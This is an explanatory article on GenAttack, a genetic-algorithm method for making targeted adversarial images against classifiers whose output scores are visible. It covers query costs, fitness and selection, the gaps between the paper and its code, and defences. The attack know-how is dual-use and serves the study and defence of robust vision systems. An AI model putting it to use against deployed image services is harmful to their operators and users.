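# GenAttack: a genetic algorithm for fooling image classifiers using only their output scores

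## Attacking an image classifier when only its output scores are visible

GenAttack is an algorithm for fooling image classifiers. It starts with an image that a neural network classifies correctly and slightly changes the pixel values until the network gives the image a label the attacker chose beforehand. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights or training data, only the ability to submit images and read the probabilities it returns. GenAttack searches for the right changes with a genetic algorithm, which keeps several candidate solutions at once and creates new ones from the better candidates. A first version of the paper appeared in May 2018. Moustafa Alzantot, Yash Sharma, Supriyo Chakraborty, Huan Zhang, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Mani Srivastava presented the final version, *GenAttack* (2019), at the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference (GECCO) in Prague in July 2019. Sharma,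 Zhang and Hsieh had earlier written *ZOO* (2017) with Pin-Yu Chen and Jinfeng Yi, and *GenAttack* mainly compares its algorithm with the attack in that paper.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by adding a perturbation, so that a model misclassifies it. The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They treated finding one as an optimisation problem, in which they searched for the shortest perturbation r that makes the network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r, where x is the original image. They found a barely visible r for every network and every image they tried. Random noise does much less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy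 to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly legible to people, but about half were still classified correctly.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of how small pixel changes can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who changes every value by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, shifts the output by εmn. The total effect grows with the number of values, even though no value changes by more than ε. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is only εm√n. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values (three per pixel), so random signs typically shift the output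 about 500 times less than the right ones. Real networks are not linear, but the arithmetic shows why an attacker wants to find the right direction to change each of a very large number of values.

The L∞ limit, δmax, keeps perturbations small by capping how much the attacker may change any single pixel value. In the GenAttack experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, δmax was 0.05, or about 13 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The limit is an imperfect proxy for invisibility. Chen and colleagues noted that the best measure of similarity between an image and its altered copy was still an open question.

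In the white-box setting, an attacker has full access to the network and can compute which way to change each pixel value. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, also gives the gradient of the output with respect to the input, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel value changes. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes this gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε according to its sign. With ε at 0.1, a convolutional network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered images from a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes.

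That figure is for an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label t, which is harder, especially when there are a thousand labels, as with the standard ImageNet classifiers. GenAttack's main experiments use targeted attacks.

### The threat model and the price of a query

In the black-box setting the attacker has no access to the inside of the network and cannot run backpropagation. What remains is a function f that takes an image of d values, each between 0 and 1, and returns K class probabilities that add up to 1. Given an original image x and a target label t, the attacker looks for an image x′ that meets two conditions:

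- argmax_c f(x′)_c = t, so that t is the class with the highest probability;
- ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δmax, so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than δmax.

The attacker can evaluate f on any valid image and read all K probabilities. Attacks under these rules are called score-based, and each evaluation of f on one image is called a query.

Queries are scarce because someone else usually runs the model. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Clarifai, which sold image recognition over the internet. After the first 2,500 predictions, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand, so an attack that used a million queries per image would cost about $2,400 per image. Commercial services also limit the rate of requests, and each answer takes time to arrive.

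Many services return less than the full list of probabilities. The Google Cloud Vision service gave scores only for its top few labels, and Google Photos showed labels with no scores at all. An attack needs many more queries when this information is missing. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues on an ImageNet classifier, the median number of queries for a targeted attack rose from 11,550 with all the probabilities to 2.7 million with the top label alone. GenAttack therefore depends on a generous assumption that every score is visible.

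Researchers still work under that assumption. In September 2026, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach described a score-based attack that trains a new small reinforcement-learning agent for each image, in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. They gave the same motive, that queries to a model behind a web interface cost money, and used the same L∞ limit of 0.05 on ImageNet. Their attack is untargeted, so its query counts are a poor basis for judging GenAttack's.

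### Substitute networks

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradient can use the gradient of a different network instead. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a substitute network to imitate the target. They started with a small set of images, such as ten of each handwritten digit, and used the target to label them. After training the substitute on these labelled images, they used its derivatives to make new ones, moving each existing image a fixed step in the direction that most affects the substitute's score for the label the target had given. They then labelled the new images with the target and repeated the process with twice as many examples. The substitute does not need to be very accurate, as long as the borders between its classes are close to the target's.

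The attacker knows everything about the substitute, so they can apply any white-box method to it. The attack relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. Against a digit classifier hosted by the online service MetaMind, 84.24% of the examples transferred. The method needs only labels, which is less information than GenAttack needs.

Transfer works poorly for targeted attacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer among five ImageNet networks on 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples made for one network cut the accuracy of another to between 5% and 39%. Targeted examples made with existing methods almost never made another network predict the target label. The untargeted examples also needed fairly large perturbations, with a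 root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is 0.09 on the unit scale and more than an L∞ limit of 0.05 allows. Examples with a root-mean-square change below 2 transferred poorly.

Liu and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to build examples that fooled several networks at once. A network outside the group often gave these examples the target label too, and some worked against Clarifai. But the attacker needs several good networks for a similar task, and a given image may still not transfer.

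### Estimating the gradient from the scores

The other route dispenses with the substitute and recovers the gradient from the target's own answers. ZOO, whose name is short for zeroth order optimisation, does this one pixel value at a time. Let L(x) be a loss that falls as the target label gains on its strongest rival, and let eᵢ be a change of 1 to the i-th value and of 0 to all the others. Then the i-th component of the gradient is approximately

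[L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

for a small h, which Chen and colleagues set at 0.0001. Each component takes two queries. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier in their experiments, accepts images of 299×299×3 = 268,203 values, so one complete gradient costs 536,406 queries. At Clarifai's price that is nearly $1,300, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradient steps.

ZOO avoids the full estimate by picking coordinates at random, in practice 128 at a time, then estimating the slope along each one and updating its value. For large images, it can also search over a coarser perturbation and concentrate on the regions where pixel values have changed most. These measures make the attack possible, but it still needs many queries because each pair gives information about only one coordinate.

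NES, short for natural evolution strategies, gets around this by changing all the values at once. Wierstra and colleagues described it in 2014 as a general way of optimising a function without derivatives, and Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), applied it to black-box attacks on image classifiers. In place of the target label's probability F at the image x, it considers the average of F over a cloud of noisy copies x + σδ, where δ is Gaussian noise and σ sets the width of the cloud. The gradient of that average has a convenient form:

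∇E[F(x + σδ)] = (1/σ) · E[δ · F(x + σδ)]

The right-hand side contains only values of F, so the attacker can approximate it by querying n noisy copies of the image and averaging. The copies come in pairs, x + σδ and x − σδ. If the first scores higher, the estimate shifts toward δ by an amount that depends on the difference in scores. Random directions in a space of this many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each new pair adds mostly new information. The attacker then moves every pixel value a fixed step according to the sign of the estimate, clips the result to the L∞ limit and repeats the process. Despite its name, the method as used here is a form of gradient ascent, because it improves a single image and uses the noisy copies only to measure the slope around it.

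AutoZOOM (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) is a descendant of ZOO that also uses random directions. To estimate the gradient, it compares the loss at x with the loss a short distance away along a random direction u, and multiplies u by the rate of change. Averaging over q directions gives a better estimate but takes more queries. Tu and colleagues set q to 1 until the attack first succeeds, then raise it to make the perturbation less visible. Their bound on the squared error at q = 1 is about four times the squared length of the true gradient. An estimate of zero would have a smaller error, so the bound guarantees very little about any single step. The attack still works, which suggests that many rough steps can replace a few precise ones. AutoZOOM also searches over a small perturbation that it enlarges to the size of the image, a technique later used in GenAttack for ImageNet.

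### Genetic algorithms and GenAttack's loop

If rough steps are enough, an attacker might not need the gradient. Genetic algorithms, popularised by John Holland's work in the 1970s, are one of the oldest ways to optimise a function using only its values. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a fitness, a number that measures how good it is. Fitter candidates are more likely to become parents. Crossover combines parts of two parents to build a child, and mutation randomly alters parts of the child. The children form the next generation, often with an unchanged copy of the fittest candidate, called the elite, so that the best solution so far is never lost.

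GenAttack doesn't need the fitness function to be smooth or even to have a gradient, but it does need the classifier's scores to grade candidates. If the classifier returned only "t" or "not t", almost every early candidate would tie for the lowest fitness, and selection would have no basis for choosing among them.

A genetic algorithm seems an odd choice when queries are limited, because every evaluation is a query and genetic algorithms are known for needing many evaluations. Their populations commonly contain hundreds or thousands of candidates, and the search space grows very quickly with the number of values that can mutate. An input to an ImageNet classifier has hundreds of thousands of such values.

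Earlier evolutionary attacks kept the search space small by changing very few pixels. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changed one pixel by any amount, so each candidate was only five numbers (two coordinates and three colour values). It used differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm, without crossover. Each child combines three randomly chosen candidates and replaces its parent only if it is fitter. With 400 candidates and up to 100 generations, an attack could use about 40,000 queries. The untargeted attack changed the label that AlexNet, an older network, gave to 16.04% of ImageNet test images. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) extended the attack to five pixels and used a fitness function that also limited visible distortion.

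GenAttack makes the opposite trade. It may change every pixel value, though none by more than δmax, and in the main experiments its population has only six members. The loop runs as follows:

1. Create N candidates by adding random noise to the original image, with no value changing by more than δmax.
2. Query the target once for each candidate, and compute a fitness that rises as the target label gains probability relative to the other labels.
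3. If the fittest candidate's top class is t, return that candidate and stop.
4. Otherwise, copy the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation.
5. Fill the remaining N − 1 places with children. For each child, draw two parents with a preference for fitter ones, take every pixel value from one parent or the other, mutate some of the values, and clip the result so that it stays within δmax of the original.
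6. Go back to step 2, unless the query limit has run out.

In NES, a gradient estimator, the attacker uses the scores of noisy copies to work out a direction, then discards the copies. In GenAttack, every image the attacker submits is a candidate, so a helpful random change can survive directly into the next generation without any estimate of the slope.

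## Scoring the candidates and choosing parents

### The starting population

In the final version of the algorithm, Alzantot and colleagues make the first candidates by adding uniform random noise between −δmax and δmax to every pixel value. In the first version, each value changed only with probability ρ, the mutation rate, and by at most αδmax, where α is the mutation range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so about 154 would change at the paper's ρ of 0.05. Their published code also changes only some values at the start, but its noise spans the full range from −δmax to δmax.

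The choice between sparse and dense noise affects how far apart the first scores are. In a linear model, where random changes mostly cancel, noise on 5% of the values typically moves the output about 0.22 times (√0.05) as far as equally strong noise on all of them. Dense noise therefore produces larger score differences for selection to use, but it doesn't bring the candidates much closer to the target label.

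### From probabilities to fitness

The obvious fitness is the target label's own probability, f(x)_t. Alzantot and colleagues found the search more efficient when the fitness also rewarded a fall in the probabilities of the other classes, and they took logarithms to avoid numerical instability. The final paper uses

F(x) = log f(x)_t − log Σ_{c≠t} f(x)_c

with natural logarithms. The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum over the other classes is just 1 − f(x)_t. Writing p for f(x)_t gives

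F = log [p / (1 − p)],

which is the logarithm of the odds of the target class. F depends on p alone and rises whenever p rises, so it ranks candidates in exactly the same order as the raw probability. Pushing down the other classes together is the same thing as raising the target, and can't by itself give this formula an advantage. Any gain over the raw score has to come from the change of scale, which alters how strongly selection prefers one candidate to another.

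The log scale matters because p is usually tiny when the attack begins. In ZOO, Chen and colleagues called the logarithm "essential" because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, Aithal and Li (2021) measured an average probability of 0.0003 for the classes that Inception-v3 did not rank first. If a mutation doubles such a probability, the raw score barely changes, but F rises by about 0.69, nearly as much as when p goes from 0.01 to 0.02.

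The first version of GenAttack had a different second term, the largest of the other probabilities:

F(x) = log f(x)_t − log max_{c≠t} f(x)_c

The earlier formula is ZOO's loss with the sign reversed and without the cut-off that stops rewarding the attacker once the target leads by a set margin. It depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. Suppose two candidates both give the target 0.02, but the first leaves the original label at 0.90 and the second has two rival labels at 0.45 each. The final formula gives both a fitness of −3.89. The earlier formula gives −3.81 and −3.11, ranking the second candidate higher because its strongest rival is weaker. This is sensible, since the target only has to beat its strongest rival. The two formulas nearly agree when a single label holds almost all the probability, as often happens early in an attack. The final paper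 still uses the largest other probability in the averaged fitness for randomised models.

The published code adds 10⁻³⁰ inside each logarithm, because a computer can round a very small probability to zero. Candidates whose target probability rounds to zero then all get the same fitness, about −69.

### Selection and temperature

To choose parents, Alzantot and colleagues turn the fitness values into probabilities with the softmax function. Candidate i has this chance of filling each parent's place:

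P(i) = exp(Fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ/τ)

The selection temperature τ controls how much differences in fitness affect which candidates are chosen as parents. The first version of the paper mentions only "normalizing" the fitness values. This can't mean dividing each value by the total, because all the values are zero or negative before the attack succeeds, and the worst candidate would be the most likely to be chosen.

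Since F is the log of the odds, the numerator simplifies to

exp(F/τ) = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/τ).

A candidate's weight is its odds for the target class raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1, a candidate with twice another's odds is twice as likely to become a parent. At τ = 0.3 the exponent is 3.33, and at τ = 0.1 it is 10.

Two candidates with target probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 have fitness values of about −4.60 and −3.89, a difference of about 0.7. The better candidate is about 10 times as likely to be chosen as a parent at τ = 0.3, and about 1,100 times as likely at τ = 0.1. If fitness were the raw probability, it would be only 1.1 times as likely even at τ = 0.1.

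Lowering the temperature could make up for that, but no single value would suit the whole attack. A temperature low enough to make a candidate at 0.02 10 times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.01 would later make a candidate at 0.45 Pictured 100,000 times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.40. With the log odds at τ = 0.3, the candidate at 0.45 is about twice as likely to be chosen.

In a population of four, the two temperatures lead to quite different choices of parents:

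| Target probability | Fitness F | Chance per draw at τ = 0.3 | Chance per draw at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | −4.60 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.012 | −4.41 | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.015 | −4.18 | 22.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.020 | −3.89 | 60.6% | 94.3% |

The code draws parents with replacement, so it can pick the same candidate as both parents of a child. In this example that happens for 43% of children at τ = 0.3 and 89% at τ = 0.1. Crossover then has no effect, and the child is a mutated copy of that candidate. With a population of four, the code makes six draws to produce three children per generation. The best candidate is drawn all six times in about 70% of generations at τ = 0.1, compared with 5% at τ = 0.3.

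Alzantot and colleagues don't give a value for τ in the paper. In the instructions for the code, Alzantot sets it to 0.1 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, both with a population of four, though the paper reports six. The ImageNet commands use a population of six and leave τ unset. The attack class defaults to 0.3, but the main program overrides this with 0.1, so ImageNet runs also use 0.1. At that value, if the best of six candidates has twice the odds of each of the others, it fills all ten parents' places about 95% of the time.

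This weakens one of the arguments for using a population. Alzantot and colleagues say that exploring several hypotheses at once makes GenAttack less likely to get stuck in poor local optima, where no small change improves the score. But at τ = 0.1, if one candidate scores well above the rest, its descendants replace theirs within a generation. The search is then close to trying N − 1 random changes to one image and keeping the best result. The population stays mixed only while its members have similar scores. Even at this τ, a candidate with 1% higher odds than another is only 10% more likely to be chosen as a parent.

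Mutation has to supply new variety after such a takeover. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) describes a related attack that also depends on mutation to keep its population of five diverse enough. An attack can also select parents by rank. The genetic attack in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) draws candidates in pairs and keeps the fitter of each pair as a parent. In a population of four, the best candidate would then fill at most half the parent places on average, however large its lead. Selecting by rank preserves more variety but makes less use of an exceptionally good candidate.

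### The elite and the stopping test

GenAttack carries the elite into the next generation unchanged. Without this rule, even a candidate chosen as both parents of every child could be lost, because mutation might make every copy of it worse.

If the classifier is deterministic, the elite gets the same scores every time, so the best fitness never falls from one generation to the next. The attacker already knows the elite's score and doesn't need to query it again, so the code counts N − 1 queries per generation, plus one extra for the first.

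The guarantee fails when the scores vary at random. The top candidate may have scored highest by chance, and its unchanged copy may score lower the next time. Scoring each candidate several times and averaging the results reduces this problem but requires more queries.

The paper's algorithm tests only the elite, the fittest candidate, for success. With the first version's fitness function, a candidate's fitness is above zero exactly when the target class scores higher than every other class, so if any candidate succeeds, the elite does too and the test detects it.

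The final fitness doesn't have this property. Suppose the classifier gives one candidate a probability of 0.35 for the target class and 0.60 for another class, and gives a second candidate 0.30 for the target and at most 0.25 for any other class. The first has the higher fitness and becomes the elite, but only the second is classified as the target. An attack that tested only the elite would miss the second candidate and keep searching. The published code avoids this by checking every candidate, which takes no extra queries because it already has all their scores.

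The attack always succeeds if the target's probability is above one half, but it can succeed with much less. With a thousand classes, a label can in principle rank first with a probability just over 0.001. GenAttack stops as soon as the target ranks first, so the image it returns may be only just across the border between two classes.

### When the scores are missing, rounded or noisy

If the model returns only its top label, the unsuccessful candidates all tie. Softmax then gives each a 1/N chance of being chosen as a parent, and the choice of elite is arbitrary.

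The probability of the top label adds little for a targeted attack, because the attacker can see the original label weakening but not whether t is gaining. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem in their own attack by starting from an image of the target class, so that t was visible from the start, and gradually moving it toward the original. Their attack needed a median of 49,624 queries with one visible probability, about four times as many as with all of them.

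When the model returned only labels, they built a substitute score by querying 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and averaging how highly the model ranked the target label t. With this method, GenAttack would need 50 queries for each candidate. It would also need a different starting point, because noisy copies of the original image would almost never receive the target label.

Attacks on models that return only labels are now a separate line of research. A recent example is *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026). These attacks generally search for the border between classes. According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), score-based attacks typically need fewer queries and succeed more often than label-only attacks.

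Rounding causes a milder form of the same problem. If a service rounds to three decimal places, every target probability below 0.0005 appears as zero, including the average of 0.0003 that Aithal and Li measured on Inception-v3. All the candidates would tie at −69 until one crossed the threshold, and that candidate would then get almost all the selection weight.

Experiments on rounding point the other way, though they tested attacks other than GenAttack. Aithal and Li reduced the outputs of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers to 8, 4 and 2 bits, and neither ZOO nor AutoZOOM succeeded any less often. This is hard to reconcile with rounding to evenly spaced levels, because two bits allow only four levels, and ZOO's test changes of 0.0001 to a pixel value would rarely move a score from one level to another. The result is weak evidence that GenAttack would still work with rounded scores, and weaker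 still for classifiers with a thousand classes.

Aithal and Li did test GenAttack with noisy scores. They added independent Gaussian noise to each output and kept the top label unchanged, with limits of 100,000 queries for the two small datasets and a million for ImageNet. The success rates of the targeted attack were:

| Standard deviation of the noise | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
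| No noise | 95.38% | 98.76% | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 38.19% | 34.75% | 70% |
| 0.00001 | 30.85% | 29.65% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 23.61% | 21.96% | 0% |

Noise this small would make no difference to most users of a classifier, but it can be much larger than the target's probability at the start of an attack. The logarithm then magnifies the noise along with the signal, and the elite is often the candidate whose score the noise raised most. An attacker can average repeated queries, but the error falls only with the square root of the number of queries, so reducing noise from 0.0001 to 0.000001 would take 10,000 queries per candidate. Aithal and Li report that their defence also worked against repeated queries.

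A defender can also mislead the search without random noise. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) alters the reported margin between the top two classes without changing the predicted label. It divides the possible margins into short intervals. Within an interval, the reported margin falls as the attack improves for some true margins and rises for others. The attacker can't tell which applies, so a better candidate may look worse.

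The jumps between these two cases are deliberate, because an earlier defence used a smooth curve and Fu and colleagues found that an attacker could get past it by switching between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever progress stalled. This tactic cut the defended classifier's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%. They list GenAttack among the attacks that rely on random search, and a false ranking could make it keep the wrong elite. However, their analysis covers only untargeted attacks, where the attacker tries to reduce the same margin that the defence alters.

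## Making new candidates by crossover, mutation and clipping

### Crossover

After GenAttack draws two parents, it builds a child by randomly copying each value from one parent or the other. It chooses separately for each of a pixel's three colour values, so a child can take a pixel's red from one parent and its blue from the other.

The choice is weighted. Alzantot and colleagues intended the fitter parent to supply more of the values, and both versions of their paper give this as the chance of copying a value from the first parent:

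p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

Here F₁ and F₂ are the fitness values of the two parents. With the paper's fitness function, the formula favors the worse parent, which is the opposite of its intended effect. Until the attack succeeds, the target's probability can't be above 0.5, so every fitness is zero or negative. The ratio of two negative numbers is positive and looks like a normal probability, but the parent with the more negative fitness gets the larger share. With fitness values of −3.89 and −4.60, the better parent supplies only 46% of the child's values.

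The formula would work if fitness were always positive. For example, if fitness were the raw target probability, parents with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 would supply 67% and 33% of the child's values.

The code that Alzantot and colleagues published avoids the problem by using the softmax selection probabilities in place of the fitness values:

p = P(1) / [P(1) + P(2)] = 1 / (1 + exp[−(F₁ − F₂)/τ])

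This depends only on the difference between the two fitness values, so their signs don't matter. The two rules give the better parent very different shares:

| Target probabilities of the parents | Printed formula | Code at τ = 0.3 | Code at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 and 0.0003 | 48% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.020 and 0.018 | 49% | 59% | 75% |
| 0.020 and 0.010 | 46% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.45 and 0.30 | 19% | 90% | 99.8% |

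Early in an attack, the printed formula splits the child almost evenly between its parents, which does little harm. The harm grows as the attack nears success, because the better parent's fitness approaches zero and so does its share of the child. If the published code produced the paper's results, the flaw doesn't affect them, but anyone who programs the attack from the paper alone will get a weaker algorithm.

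The code's rule favours the fitter candidate twice, first when drawing parents and again when choosing which parent supplies each of the child's values. At τ = 0.1, the second preference is so strong that crossover mixes the parents very little. When one parent has twice the other's odds of being classified as the target, a CIFAR-10 child takes about three of its 3,072 values from the weaker parent.

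Whatever weighting crossover uses, a child's expected score in a linear model lies between its parents' scores. A child beats both only if it happens to inherit the more useful values from each, in which case selection keeps it. Crossover also can't produce a value that neither parent has, so new values have to come from mutation.

### Mutation

Mutation adds random noise to some of the child's values. For the i-th value of the perturbation, which we can call eᵢ, the rule is

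eᵢ ← eᵢ + bᵢuᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is a random number drawn evenly from −αδmax to αδmax. The mutation rate ρ therefore sets how many values change, and the mutation range α sets how far they can move. The noise adds to whatever the child inherited, so changes accumulate over the generations. Every child goes through mutation, and only the elite is exempt.

Mutation changes, on average, a fraction ρ of the values in an image, which is about 39 of the 784 values in an MNIST image at the paper's ρ of 0.05. The commands that Alzantot recommends for running the code use quite different settings. In the table, "GA baseline" is the paper's name for GenAttack without its two additions for large images.

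| Images and source of the settings | ρ | α | Values altered per child | Largest alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, paper | 0.05 | 1.0 | 39 | 0.30 |
| MNIST, recommended command | 0.30 | 0.5 | 235 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, paper | 0.05 | 1.0 | 154 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, recommended command | 0.05 | 0.25 | 154 | 0.0125 |
| ImageNet, first version of the paper | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 27 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, recommended command for the GA baseline | 0.005 | 0.15 | 1,341 | 0.0075 |

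In a linear model with equal weights, a mutation's typical effect on the output is proportional to α√ρ, because random changes partly cancel. This value is almost the same for the two ImageNet settings (0.0100 and 0.0106), even though one makes a few large changes and the other makes many small ones. For MNIST, the recommended command makes the typical effect about 22% larger than the paper's settings do. The CIFAR-10 command makes it only a quarter as large, because it changes the same number of values but each change is a quarter of the size.

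In the linear model, random mutations can also make steady progress. Each mutation is as likely to raise the target's score as to lower it, so if five children all start as copies of one parent, the chance that none of them improves on it is only 1 in 32. The best of the five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so each generation gains about that much. With the paper's CIFAR-10 settings, the gain is about 0.27% of the largest shift the L∞ limit allows.

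For ImageNet images with the first version's settings, the same calculation gives about 0.0013% per generation. An attack on a large image needs a smaller share of the possible shift, because small changes add up over more values, but progress is still much slower. Real networks respond less predictably than a linear model, particularly to large changes, which is a reason to prefer smaller mutations than this calculation implies.

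### Clipping

Clipping moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. It enforces both the L∞ limit, δmax, and the range of valid pixel values. If δmax is 0.05 and a mutation adds 0.03 to an inherited change of 0.04, the L∞ limit reduces the total from 0.07 to 0.05. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel value of 0.98 can go down by 0.05 but up by only 0.02. The black background of an MNIST digit can only get brighter, so clipping removes every negative change there.

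In the paper, GenAttack clips each child before adding it to the population. This makes values collect at the limits, ±δmax, because half of all mutations to a value at a limit point outward and clipping cancels them. If a value mutates repeatedly with α = 1 and selection has no effect on it, it will be exactly at one of the limits about 31% of the time in the long run.

The published code stores perturbations and clips only the image that it sends to the model, so the next generation inherits the unclipped values. A stored value can therefore drift far beyond the limit, δmax, while the submitted image stays within it. For example, if the stored value is 0.08 and δmax is 0.05, a mutation of −0.01 leaves 0.07, which is still clipped to 0.05, so the submitted image doesn't change.

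This probably pushes many pixel values to the limit and holds them there, although that is inferred from the code, not measured. The size of the effect would depend on the settings. With the recommended MNIST command, a stored value typically drifts δmax from zero after 12 mutations, which take about 40 rounds at a mutation rate of 0.30. With the CIFAR-10 command, the same drift takes 48 mutations, or about 960 rounds, so many attacks could end before it has much effect.

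When noise is stored unclipped, small mutations can't move a value off the limit if it has drifted far past it. This helps if the value is at the correct limit, because in a linear model the best perturbation has every value at the limit. Some later attacks search only among perturbations of that kind. But a value at the wrong limit is just as hard to move, and it may have to drift a long way back before the model's scores improve.

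### One generation on a four-pixel image

A very small example shows how the steps fit together. Take a grey image with four pixel values, 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.98, and let δmax be 0.05. The population has three candidates, with τ = 0.3, ρ = 0.25 and α = 1. All the scores here are invented. The first four columns of numbers give the change to each pixel value:

| Candidate | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Target probability | Chance per draw |
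|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.020 | 55.7% |
| B | −0.01 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 | 0.018 | 38.9% |
| C | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.010 | 5.3% |

The classifier doesn't give any of the three images the target label, so the attack continues. Image A has the highest fitness, so it goes into the next generation unchanged. Children fill the other two places.

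Suppose the algorithm draws A and B as parents of the first child. Under the code's rule, each value has a 59% chance of coming from A. In this example, the child takes its first and last values from A and the middle two from B. For the second child, the algorithm draws A twice, so crossover copies A. With ρ at 0.25, mutation alters one value in four on average. Here it adds 0.03 to the first value of child 1 and 0.04 to the last value of child 2.

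| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 after crossover | +0.04 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Child 1 after mutation | +0.07 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Child 1 after clipping | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Child 2 after crossover | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Child 2 after mutation | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Child 2 after clipping | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

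The L∞ limit caps child 1 at +0.05. The last change to child 2 is within that limit but would raise the pixel value to 1.01, so clipping reduces the change to +0.02. The attacker submits two images, with pixel values of 0.25, 0.45, 0.75, 0.97 and 0.24, 0.47, 0.71, 1.00. These are the only new queries, because A already has a score.

Suppose the model gives the target label a probability of 0.031 for child 1 and 0.017 for child 2. Child 1 becomes the new elite and is about 4.5 times as likely as A to be drawn as a parent. It combines A's change to the first pixel with B's changes to the second and third, and mutation has strengthened the change to the first pixel. Child 2 scores lower than the candidate it copied, but this wastes only one query because A is still in the population.

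The difference between the paper and the code would show up in the next generation. Suppose a descendant of child 1 inherits the first value and mutation changes it by −0.01. In the paper's version the value goes from +0.05 to +0.04, but in the code it goes from +0.07 to +0.06, and the model still receives +0.05.

### Other programs called GenAttack

Many researchers run attacks from a software library instead of the original code. One such library is MindArmour, a security library for MindSpore, Huawei's software for building neural networks. Its genetic attack, in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019), cites the paper by Alzantot and colleagues as its origin. It uses the official code's crossover rule, but most of the other parts are different.

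The fitness is the target's probability minus the sum of all the others, without logarithms. For a model whose probabilities add up to 1, this equals 2p − 1, where p is the target's probability. Selection therefore has almost no effect early in an attack. At the default temperature τ of 0.3, a candidate with p = 0.02 is only 7% more likely to become a parent than one with p = 0.01. If the fitness were the target's log odds, it would be about 10 times as likely. In a population of six with nearly equal chances, the best candidate is a parent of about 31% of the children. With log odds, a candidate with twice the odds of each of the others would be a parent of about 89%.

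MindSpore draws each starting noise value between 0 and 0.2 and clips it to the L∞ limit, which is 0.15 by default. Every candidate therefore begins as a brighter copy of the original image, and a quarter of the changes are exactly at the limit. With a limit of 0.05, three quarters would be. The candidates start much more alike than in the original algorithm, where the noise can be positive or negative.

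Mutation draws a number between −0.5 and 0.5 and clips it to the mutation range, which is −0.03 to 0.03 with the default settings. About 94% of the draws fall outside that range, so nearly every altered value moves up or down by the full 0.03. In the original, all step sizes within the range are equally likely.

The most serious difference is that MindArmour clips each image to the valid range of pixel values but doesn't apply the L∞ limit again after the start. Mutation can then push values past the limit, so the attack can return an image that might not count as a success under the paper's rules. With the default settings and a CIFAR-10-sized image, about three values per child would exceed the limit after the first round of mutation.

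MindArmour also scores the elite again in every generation and counts that as a query. With a population of six, it uses 6,000 queries in 1,000 generations, compared with 5,001 by the official count. It stops there by default, while the paper allows 100,000 queries for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a million for ImageNet. If the user turns on decaying mutation, which shrinks the changes when progress stalls, MindArmour carries its record of past progress from one image to the next, so the result for an image can depend on which images came before it.

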